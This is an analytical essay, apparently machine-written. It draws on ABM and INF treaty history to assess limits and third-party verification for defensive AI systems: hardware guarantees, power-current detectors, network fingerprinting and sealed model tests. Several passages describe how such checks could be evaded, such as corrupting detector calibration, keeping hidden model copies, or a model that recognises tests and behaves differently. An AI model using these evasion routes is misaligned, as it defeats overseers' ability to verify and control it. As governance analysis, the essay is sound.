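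Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold at most 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota. It shut that site down in 1976. A hundred interceptors could not have protected either country from an enemy with thousands of warheads.

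Other clauses kept the number of launchers a meaningful measure of each side's defences. They banned launchers that held several interceptors or reloaded rapidly, and interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. They also barred both sides from giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. Both sides could still modernise their existing systems.

The treaty restricted where each side could build large radars. A factory can turn out interceptors fairly quickly, but a radar large enough to track hundreds of warheads takes years to build and is too big to hide, so a country planning a breakout would have to start with its radars. Both sides also needed large radars to warn them of an attack, and these look much like the ones used for missile defense. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face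 outward, where, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains, they would not help to defend the interior. A radar there can detect approaching missiles but cannot track them once they have flown past it towards the cities behind, whereas a radar deep inside the country could track them almost to their targets and guide interceptors to them.

Under the rule, each side could check where a building stood and which way it faced instead of having to judge the other's intentions. They could do this with satellite photographs, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

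### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. CIA analysts compared it with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. According to a press report, *SIBERIAN RADAR FACILITY CALLED MOST SERIOUS ABM VIOLATION*, the radar stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed northeast across Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* describes the American fear that it could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence.

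US officials disagreed about what the new Soviet radar in Siberia was for. The New York Times' *C.I.A. SAYS NEW RADAR IN SIBERIA IS 'POTENTIALLY QUITE VULNERABLE'* (1986) quotes Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, who said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. CIA officials thought the radar could provide early warning. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

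Documents published or described in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the CIA officials were right. A secret CIA report of June 1986 concluded that the radar would close a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage, and that the builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. That December, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official, admitted in an internal note that the radar breached the treaty because its antenna faced the country's interior.

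The Soviet government took almost three more years to say so in public. In September 1987 it let members of the US Congress visit the site, where their party took more than 1,000 photographs. In October Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but the US secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on dismantlement. In November a Soviet memorandum, *CONSIDERATIONS On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, countered that the United States had put a new radar into service outside its own territory, at Thule in Greenland. In August 1988, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, a senior Soviet arms-control official privately conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place. That month's treaty review still ended in deadlock, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that Washington declared new nuclear arms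 agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union tore down the radar. In September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it an "open violation" the next month.

The rule gave the United States years of warning, since American officials spotted the radar in 1983 and did not expect it to work before 1987. It was much less useful for judging Soviet intentions, because a government cutting costs and a government planning a nationwide shield might have built the same thing in the same place. The Soviet Union chose a cheaper site and faced six years of suspicion as a result. An AI builder should expect similar treatment for an innocent breach, so it should avoid committing to limits that its own engineers will be tempted to ignore for convenience.

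### Withdrawal, and the quarrel over Europe

Either country could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, supporters of withdrawal argued that the United States had to leave to test and build a limited national defence.

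President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

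The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made it hard for a country to build a large missile defense soon after withdrawing. The United States had no working interceptor site when it withdrew in 2002, put its first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004, and had only 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. A builder that withdrew from an agreement limiting defensive AI might be able to exceed the limits much faster, because it might only need to load a different model onto the same machines.

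After the treaty ended, the United States tried to reassure Russia through openness. In 2007 it planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against missiles from Iran. It offered to let Russian officers visit the sites and to leave the system switched off until Iran had tested missiles that could reach Europe. In 2009 President Obama replaced this plan with one that used smaller interceptors, first on ships and later on land in Romania and Poland. In 2011 American officials invited Russia to watch a flight test and measure the interceptor with its own sensors.

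Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that the system would not be directed against its missiles, backed by limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors. NATO would give only a political statement. The United States wanted to stay free to expand the system if Iran or North Korea built more missiles, and the Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty that limited missile defence. The United States cancelled the fastest planned interceptor in 2013 for its own reasons, and Russia did not accept this as a concession. The talks ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

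American assurances covered the system as it stood, but Russia was asking about its future. A few dozen interceptors plainly could not stop hundreds of Russian missiles, and a visit or a flight test could help confirm that. But neither could show how many interceptors would be there in twenty years. Russia may also have wanted the dispute to divide NATO, in which case no offer would have satisfied it.

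Openness was better suited to a narrower Russian complaint, that the launchers in Romania and Poland could hold Tomahawk cruise missiles because they resemble the ones that fire Tomahawks from ships. In January 2022 the United States offered to let Russia confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so nobody learned whether the offer would have worked.

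### Golden Dome

Earlier American administrations said that their national missile defence was meant to stop small attacks, and they relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any foe, including Russia and China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have banned. In May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion.

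Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement that May. China's foreign ministry urged Washington to drop it and said it would turn space into a battlefield. The Kremlin reacted more mildly at first, calling the plan America's own affair but a reason to resume arms-control talks. In September Putin offered to keep observing the limits of New START, the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that interceptors in space could undo the offer.

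Either government could make statements like these whatever its intentions, so what they build is better evidence. According to American officials, China tested a weapon in 2021 that flew around the world before gliding towards its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from directions that American defences do not cover. The test came before Golden Dome, which suggests that Beijing was already planning for a larger shield than the one it faced. A builder of defensive AI should likewise expect rivals to plan against the system it could have in ten years.

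### What a builder could limit in an AI system

The main limits proposed for AI restrict what a system can do, which requests it will carry out, where it acts and how large it is.

| Limit | Example for a stabilization system | What enforces it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The model cannot design pathogens | Filtered training data, removal of the skill, tests before use | Further training can restore the skill |
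| **Use** | The model refuses to attack another state, even on its operator's orders | Training, and a separate program that blocks forbidden actions | The operator can trick or retrain the model |
| **Place** | The software runs only in countries that have agreed to it | A cryptographic key that each host country holds | What the builder learns in one country is useful in others |
| **Scale** | No more than 10,000 copies run at once | A register of chips, and locks in the hardware | Better software does more with the same chips |

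Patell and Guest point out that dangerous skills may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a builder who wants to limit a system would have to actively suppress them. The builder loses little by suppressing skills the defence doesn't need. A system that patches software, for example, doesn't need to design pathogens, track submarines or write propaganda. But a model that cannot write exploits cannot confirm many of the flaws it finds, so the skill that worries a rival most is one of the hardest to give up. The builder could confine exploit-writing to a sealed test network, but the rival would then have to trust that the network was really sealed.

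Use limits leave the skill in place and rely on the model to refuse. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways to talk models out of their restrictions. The closest precedent that Patell and Guest cite is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. It stops a rogue officer, but a president can release the codes, so it does little to reassure Moscow about the president. Refusals likewise do little to reassure a rival about the builder if the builder can switch them off.

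Limits on where a weapon can operate are easier to define than a rule against striking first, which requires determining who attacked whom. A geofence, a boundary written into the weapon's software, requires only the weapon's location. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American long-range missile, that disables itself on entering forbidden airspace. A geofence for computer networks could use the expiring signatures already proposed for chips, which the host country would renew every day. However, a flaw that the system finds in a friendly country's power stations probably exists in the rival's as well, and the builder could exploit it with other software.

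A cap on the number of copies limits how much the system can do at once. At 15.4 hours per intrusion, the median in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 copies could attempt about 156 intrusions a day and 10,000 copies about 15,600. A hundred copies might be enough to chase rogue agents through a few consenting countries but too few to paralyse a large state overnight. Nobody knows how high the cap could go before such an attack became possible, and a large outbreak of rogue agents might require far more copies than a rival would accept.

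### Active shields

A country with a weapon that could only defend would not have to choose between protecting itself and reassuring its rivals. Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, calls such a system an active shield. His example is a set of devices in space that detect a thousand missiles taking off, identify this as an apparent first strike, and shoot them down. No general would command the devices from day to day. They would fire only at mass launches, so their owner could not use them to attack a few satellites or blockade space.

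Drexler adds that designers could make the shield unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. This partly answers Jervis's worry about city defences, because a builder that launched a mass attack would lose its missiles to its own shield. Other countries could inspect the key designs, components and production steps without learning how to make all of them.

The shield is neutral only if any first strike would have to be the kind of attack it is built to stop. A builder could instead open with a cyberattack, or with too few missiles to trigger the shield, and the shield would then block the rival's mass retaliation.

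Patell and Guest set further conditions. Rivals must be confident that the weapon is a real shield and that the builder is not making unconstrained replacements. Shields must make up a large share of the arsenal, or the builder could attack with the rest. Neither side may be able to fool the sensors. The builder would have reason to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and a rival would have reason to hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each would push for triggers it secretly knew how to fool. An imperfect shield could still help if it made a first strike likely to fail.

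A stabilization system might stop only programs that several independent sensors had flagged as copying themselves without permission. If one government ran all the sensors, it could flag any program it liked. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* proposes shields whose parts watch one another, with enough combined force to overcome any part that goes rogue. The institute, a non-profit that promotes work on advanced technologies, concedes that this would take unprecedented surveillance. A rival that fears espionage as much as attack might prefer no shield.

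Patell and Guest also describe the reverse arrangement, automatic degradation, in which the builder's own assets lock or fail if it strikes first. For example, a switch might cut power to its military data centres. An attacker may only need to jam an active shield's sensors to keep it from firing. Falsely triggering automatic degradation may be harder, because a rival would have to forge convincing evidence of an attack, but doing so would cripple an innocent builder.

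One precedent for an automatic penalty is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to enforce it, so a physical switch would be more dependable than a legal trigger.

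### Guarantees built into chips

Most of these limits are in software, which the builder can replace. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would move enforcement into hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor that accompanies each AI chip inside a secure enclosure. This processor could block work that broke agreed rules and report what the chip had done in statements that others could verify. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable itself.

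Rivals would need to trust the design, and they have reason to be cautious, since many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the device together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock unless their outputs matched, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps made by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

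They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking perhaps one device in a thousand at random for exhaustive testing. If a builder slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and with 3,000 it would do so 95% of the time. Sampling therefore works against a builder that needs many altered chips to train a large forbidden model, but hardly works against one that wants to smuggle a finished model out of the protected system, because a single altered device may be enough for that and the sample would miss it 999 times in 1,000.

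A builder could also keep a stockpile of existing ordinary chips, so governments would have to register those chips and watch for secret data centres.

The technology is not ready, and Patell and Guest cited its designers' estimate in February 2026 that development might still take "several years". Security modules already in commercial chips could serve as a stopgap, but manufacturers designed them to stop ordinary thieves and hackers, and a state that owns the chips can spend months attacking one in a laboratory. A builder that expects to need these guarantees should start the joint design work well in advance, because every ordinary chip sold in the meantime adds to the stockpile.

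### New weapons from ordinary research

Even perfect limits on an AI system may not limit what people do with its discoveries. Patell and Guest warn that a model that refused all military work could still advance science and engineering, and that its owner could turn the results into weapons without further help from the model. For instance, better batteries improve torpedoes. A ban wide enough to prevent this would also block much of the research that makes AI valuable.

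The missile treaty dealt with the same difficulty by allowing research and banning later steps that satellites could see, such as testing an interceptor in orbit or deploying one. The boundary was never quite clear, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit failed partly over whether the treaty confined tests of space weapons to the laboratory. A builder could accept similar bans on testing and deploying particular weapons. These would work tolerably well for missiles and submarines, which need years of trials in the open, but badly for cyber weapons, which their makers can test out of sight on a simulated network.

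### Limited systems that build unlimited successors

A restrained AI system could also help its owner build an unrestrained one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their next versions. A limit on today's model might therefore not apply to its successor.

Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. The rule would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The rule would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and the rule is designed to prevent that. The same technique could also make a bad principle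 permanent.

A refusal also would not stop human engineers from building the successor themselves or with an older model. It would slow them down, which has some value if rivals can see the work in progress. The missile treaty was more practical because it banned even the base for a nationwide defence, so preparations counted as a breach. An AI agreement could likewise forbid the builder to train any model above an agreed level without the guarantee, whichever system or person did the work. Enforcing that ban would depend on finding secret projects, which no promise by the limited system can do.

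### Why computing power is a poor yardstick

An agreed limit requires a measure, and most proposals use the number of operations needed to train a model, because large clusters of chips are comparatively easy to count. This may be a poor measure of what a model can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models.

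LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that many proposed arms control agreements assume only large, closely watched clusters can produce dangerous models. If much smaller clusters are enough, a builder could stay under a compute cap and still produce such models. The cap could still catch some models, since another user replied that Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations.

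Anthropic now favours a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations. A lower threshold would help for a while. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in just over two years. A rival would not know how fast the builder's algorithms were improving, because companies usually keep such figures secret.

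Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but notes that this loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A builder could therefore stay within such a limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking.

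In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They judge that their basic accounting method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The limit would slow the builder down but would not cap how capable its AI eventually became.

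Computing power is a better measure of how many copies of a model can run at once than of how capable the model is, so a cap on the chips that run a stabilization system is more useful than a cap on the computing power used to train it. Even that cap would become looser as each copy became more capable or needed fewer chips, so it would have to be revised often and paired with tests of what the model can do. The missile treaty called for a review every five years. If each chip could do three times as much useful work every year, a cap left unchanged until the first review would by then permit 243 times as much work as it did originally.

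## Third-party inspection

A limit on a defensive AI system reassures a rival only if an inspector the rival trusts can check that the builder is keeping to it. The inspector needs access to do this, which is dangerous for the builder. The weights of a large model fit on a few storage drives, so an inspector who could copy them could steal the system. An inspector who learned only which warning signs the system detects could teach attackers to avoid them, and knowledge of the power and cooling equipment would help anyone planning sabotage.

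If the builder keeps inspectors away from everything sensitive, the inspectors will see only rows of computers that could be doing almost anything. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

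### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. Fear of secret cheating cannot explain the failures by itself, because a state could always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn other things, such as where their defences are weak. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains by attacking.

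In a simplified form of their model, a state that has promised not to arm can try to do so in secret. The attempt costs *k* and has a probability *s* of succeeding, and success is worth *G*. If the attempt fails, the other side still detects it with probability *t*. Keeping the agreement brings a reward *R*, which the state loses if the other side detects the attempt or if it succeeds, since a newly armed state will show its weapons to gain leverage. It keeps its promise when

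[*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

Suppose a state loses 2 units by trying to cheat, has a 10% chance of success, gains 50 if it succeeds, and receives 10 for complying. Cheating has an expected gain of 3, apart from any reward for complying, so the other side must detect at least 22% of failed attempts to deter it. Inspectors who detect half of them would be enough, unlike spies and satellites that detect 10%. Now suppose the inspecting state values peace at 40 and an attack at 30. If its inspectors' discoveries raise the value of an attack to 45, it will break the agreement itself. The two sides could restrict the inspectors until an attack is worth less than 40 again, but detection might then fall below 22%, and no agreement would work.

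Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to allow them, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material had become, a shortage that was tolerable only while it stayed secret.

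Iraq is a more worrying case for a builder. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that guarded Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear of a coup. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An honest builder might also refuse access for reasons unrelated to aggression, so a rival that treats every refusal as proof of aggression could start an unnecessary war.

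The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and the trade-off may not have caused all of them. But the same worry recurs in the private papers of very different governments, which is good evidence that it matters.

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explained why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and when a technology is widely used, they will learn about much besides the weapon they came to check.

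| | Few uses | Uses throughout the army and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: almost no agreements |

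Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the bottom right corner, which they call a dead zone. They suggest that states regulate behaviour there instead of capabilities. For instance, a builder could promise never to enter a foreign network without consent. But a rival would learn of a violation only after the intrusion, if at all.

Their forecast may be too bleak for a stabilization system, because the machines that run it are easier to single out than the software. Ordinary businesses use AI everywhere, but few activities need thousands of advanced AI chips in one place. Inspectors can also examine digital records with a program that reports only a single answer, which they could never do with a shipyard. Harack (2026) argues on similar grounds in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

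### What the superpowers let each other see

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed this "Open Skies" plan as espionage. The Soviet Union had more to lose, since its secrecy concealed how few long-range bombers it had, while much about American bases was already public. Eisenhower later said he had been sure the Soviets would refuse, so he risked little by making the offer, and it proved little about American intentions. A year later, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission.

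A much narrower kind of access worked in 1986, when the Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests and American officials doubted that anyone could verify a permanent ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near both countries' main test sites. By July American scientists were recording near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where they found that the ground carried seismic signals well, which made small explosions easier to detect. A seismometer records only ground motion, so the Soviet military risked little by allowing it. Even so, when Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. In 1988 the two governments officially measured each other's tests.

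The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 gave every participating state a right to inspect suspicious military activity. The host could not refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted three that year. It had to answer a request within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and they could stay for 48 hours. Inspectors could not enter restricted areas or look inside military vehicles and aircraft, but they could see whether an exercise was roughly what the host had announced. The United States carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

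The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared sites, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. Once they had arrived in the country and named a site, the host had nine hours to take them there. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

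Hidden production was harder to rule out. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a very similar first stage. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand when its officials realised they could not let Soviet inspectors into American plants on those terms. The negotiators settled on monitoring the factory gate. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a sensor at the gate showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but American officials thought the remaining risk acceptable.

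Politics also made this possible. Gorbachev and his colleagues had concluded that their generals resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that states which expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A builder should therefore prepare inspection methods in advance, because the opportunity may be brief.

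Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019. Bans without inspection have done worse. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The treaty's inspectors also had an advantage that AI inspectors will lack, because a destroyed missile can't be used again and building another takes a factory. A builder could delete a forbidden AI model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

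On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested whether inspectors could find nuclear warheads at sea. The Americans put a radiation detector against the launch tube of a cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. Within minutes it picked up the signatures of uranium and plutonium. A different detector, on a Soviet helicopter, sensed the warhead from tens of metres away. But the American detector recorded a detailed radiation spectrum, which can reveal something about how a warhead is made.

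### Revealing only the agreed fact

American and Russian laboratories later developed "information barriers" to deal with this. A sealed computer takes the detector's reading, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector a green or red light. The inspector learns whether the object is a warhead without seeing the spectrum.

Third-party inspection is an example of the structured transparency that Drexler relies on to calm rivals' fears. For AI, the builder's secrets would enter a sealed process that releases only an answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, using a small "trusted cluster" of computers inside two layers of security. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they know that the test is genuine. The builder controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they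 leave and limits how much information comes out.

Inspection that reports only pass-or-fail results is promising because even a dishonest inspector could not use those results to smuggle out a useful part of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains eight trillion bits, while a thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most a thousand bits.

But even a one-bit answer can reveal a secret. If the question is whether the model can break into a hardened military network, a "yes" could alarm the rival as much as news of a capability gain. The two sides have to choose questions whose answers both can accept, such as whether the model exceeds an agreed limit. A narrow question also gives narrow assurance, and an inspector who sees only a pass result cannot follow up on anything odd.

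Baker and colleagues consider human auditors, who could devise new tests as they go. They cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that volunteers might do this in physical isolation. Another option is an AI auditor, and the builder could watch its memory being wiped afterward. In 2025 it was unclear when AI would be good enough for the job. After the break-ins at AISI's simulated network in 2026, lack of skill looks like a smaller obstacle than getting both sides to trust the same auditing model.

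Some chips already support Confidential Computing, in which each party encrypts its data and releases it only to a program that everyone has approved, and the chip signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that AISI used such tools in a pilot for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, but doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own Confidential Computing technologies and those of its competitor AMD.

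### An AI inspection, step by step

Baker and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. In their framework, the Verifier must establish that the Prover did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. For a stabilization system, inspectors must also confirm that the model they tested is the one in service.

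The builder would declare its data centres by listing its large groups of AI chips, who owns them and what they are being used for. Their locations are less sensitive than model weights or algorithms, though a rival could use them as a list of targets. The superpowers accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. The builder would declare details of its models only through sealed tests.

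To confirm that the declaration is complete, inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the scrapyard and ask to see a random sample. Suppose the builder has registered 500,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 2%. If inspectors asked to see 150 registered chips chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. But this method cannot find chips that were never registered, such as those made in secret or bought before tracking began.

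To find secret AI projects, inspectors would need satellite images, suppliers' records, interviews and whistleblowers. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its early Gemini models. A secret state project could employ fewer people and vet them carefully, and it will need even fewer as AI takes over the engineering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing tools such as remote video inspections on export controls first, which would let chip exporters find weaknesses in the tools before a rival's security depended on them.

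**Inspectors could check what a chip is running by measuring its electric current**, because the pattern of current depends on the chip's work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around one chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector only to permitted work, which here meant answering requests with a finished model or sitting idle. The detector was designed to flag anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training that he hid among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

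The permitted work produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the signals. The test also used a single chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. A cheating operator might evade detection by corrupting the calibration. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings that were supposed to contain only permitted work, the detector missed every window of one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the calibration recordings closely.

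A current sensor could help enforce a ban on training stronger successors, but it could not show whether a finished stabilization system was defending or attacking a network.

Monitoring the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster comes closer to answering that question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, building on earlier ideas that include the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues. Taps on every cable compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. The inspectors store these fingerprints while the builder keeps the data itself. The inspectors then pick some fingerprints, and the builder must send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. If the builder has altered the data, the fingerprints will not match.

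The design uses optical splitters that let each side watch the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processor. It also scrambles the timing and technical labels of messages, because a cheat might use them to hide a code. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing false reporting if one record in a thousand were false, but only about a 0.3% chance if one in a million were. Random checks are therefore unlikely to find a single attack among millions of repairs, although a rival that suspected an intrusion on a particular night could ask inspectors to examine that night's records.

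Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, not a finished device. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Inspectors would still have to search the building for unregistered cables, and hidden messages could survive in the content itself.

Inspectors can test the model inside a sealed facility to check the agreed limits, for example that it cannot design pathogens or that it refuses to attack foreign networks. The builder will want to see the questions beforehand to make sure they don't extract secrets, but the inspectors will want to hide them because the builder could train the model to pass. One compromise is to agree publicly on the types of test and keep the exact questions secret until both sides have finished. Passing would still be limited evidence, because refusals are unreliable and a model that can recognise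 a test may behave differently outside it.

Inspectors need to confirm that the deployed model is the one they tested. When they finish testing, they record a hash of the model's weights. The hash changes if even one weight does. It should also cover the model's instructions and tools, since changing these could turn a defensive model to attack without changing its weights. Checking a stored file against the hash is simple, but showing that the chips ran that file requires either chips that sign trustworthy certificates for their own work or a sealed facility that repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results. Repeated runs can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, so a cheat could hide small changes among those differences.

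A defence against new threats will also need frequent updates, each with a new hash. If testing takes ten days and the builder updates the model weekly, inspectors will always be examining an old version. The agreement would need a fast test for small updates and a rule for emergencies, perhaps allowing an untested version to run for 48 hours only on the builder's own networks.

A small, hidden deployment of a model could escape all five steps. Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but warn that small deployments of a powerful model may also be dangerous. A builder could pass every inspection of its large data centres while running a stolen or duplicated copy somewhere else. On-chip security or network taps might eventually prove that every copy stays encrypted on known machines. Until then, inspection can make a large, sustained attack harder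 to prepare, but a rival will still need good defences against a small one.

### What could start now

Governments could begin with methods that depend on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor anything continuously. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but that states could probably evade technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

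| Step | Possible with existing methods | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration** | A register of sites and chips | Thresholds that keep pace with better algorithms |
| **Completeness** | Site visits, satellite images, interviews, whistleblowers | Reliable tracing of chips already sold |
| **Running work** | Cameras and basic power readings | Network taps, tamper-proof sensors, secure calibration |
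| **Model tests** | Supervised tests by outside experts | Sealed clusters that rivals both trust, and tests that resist deception |
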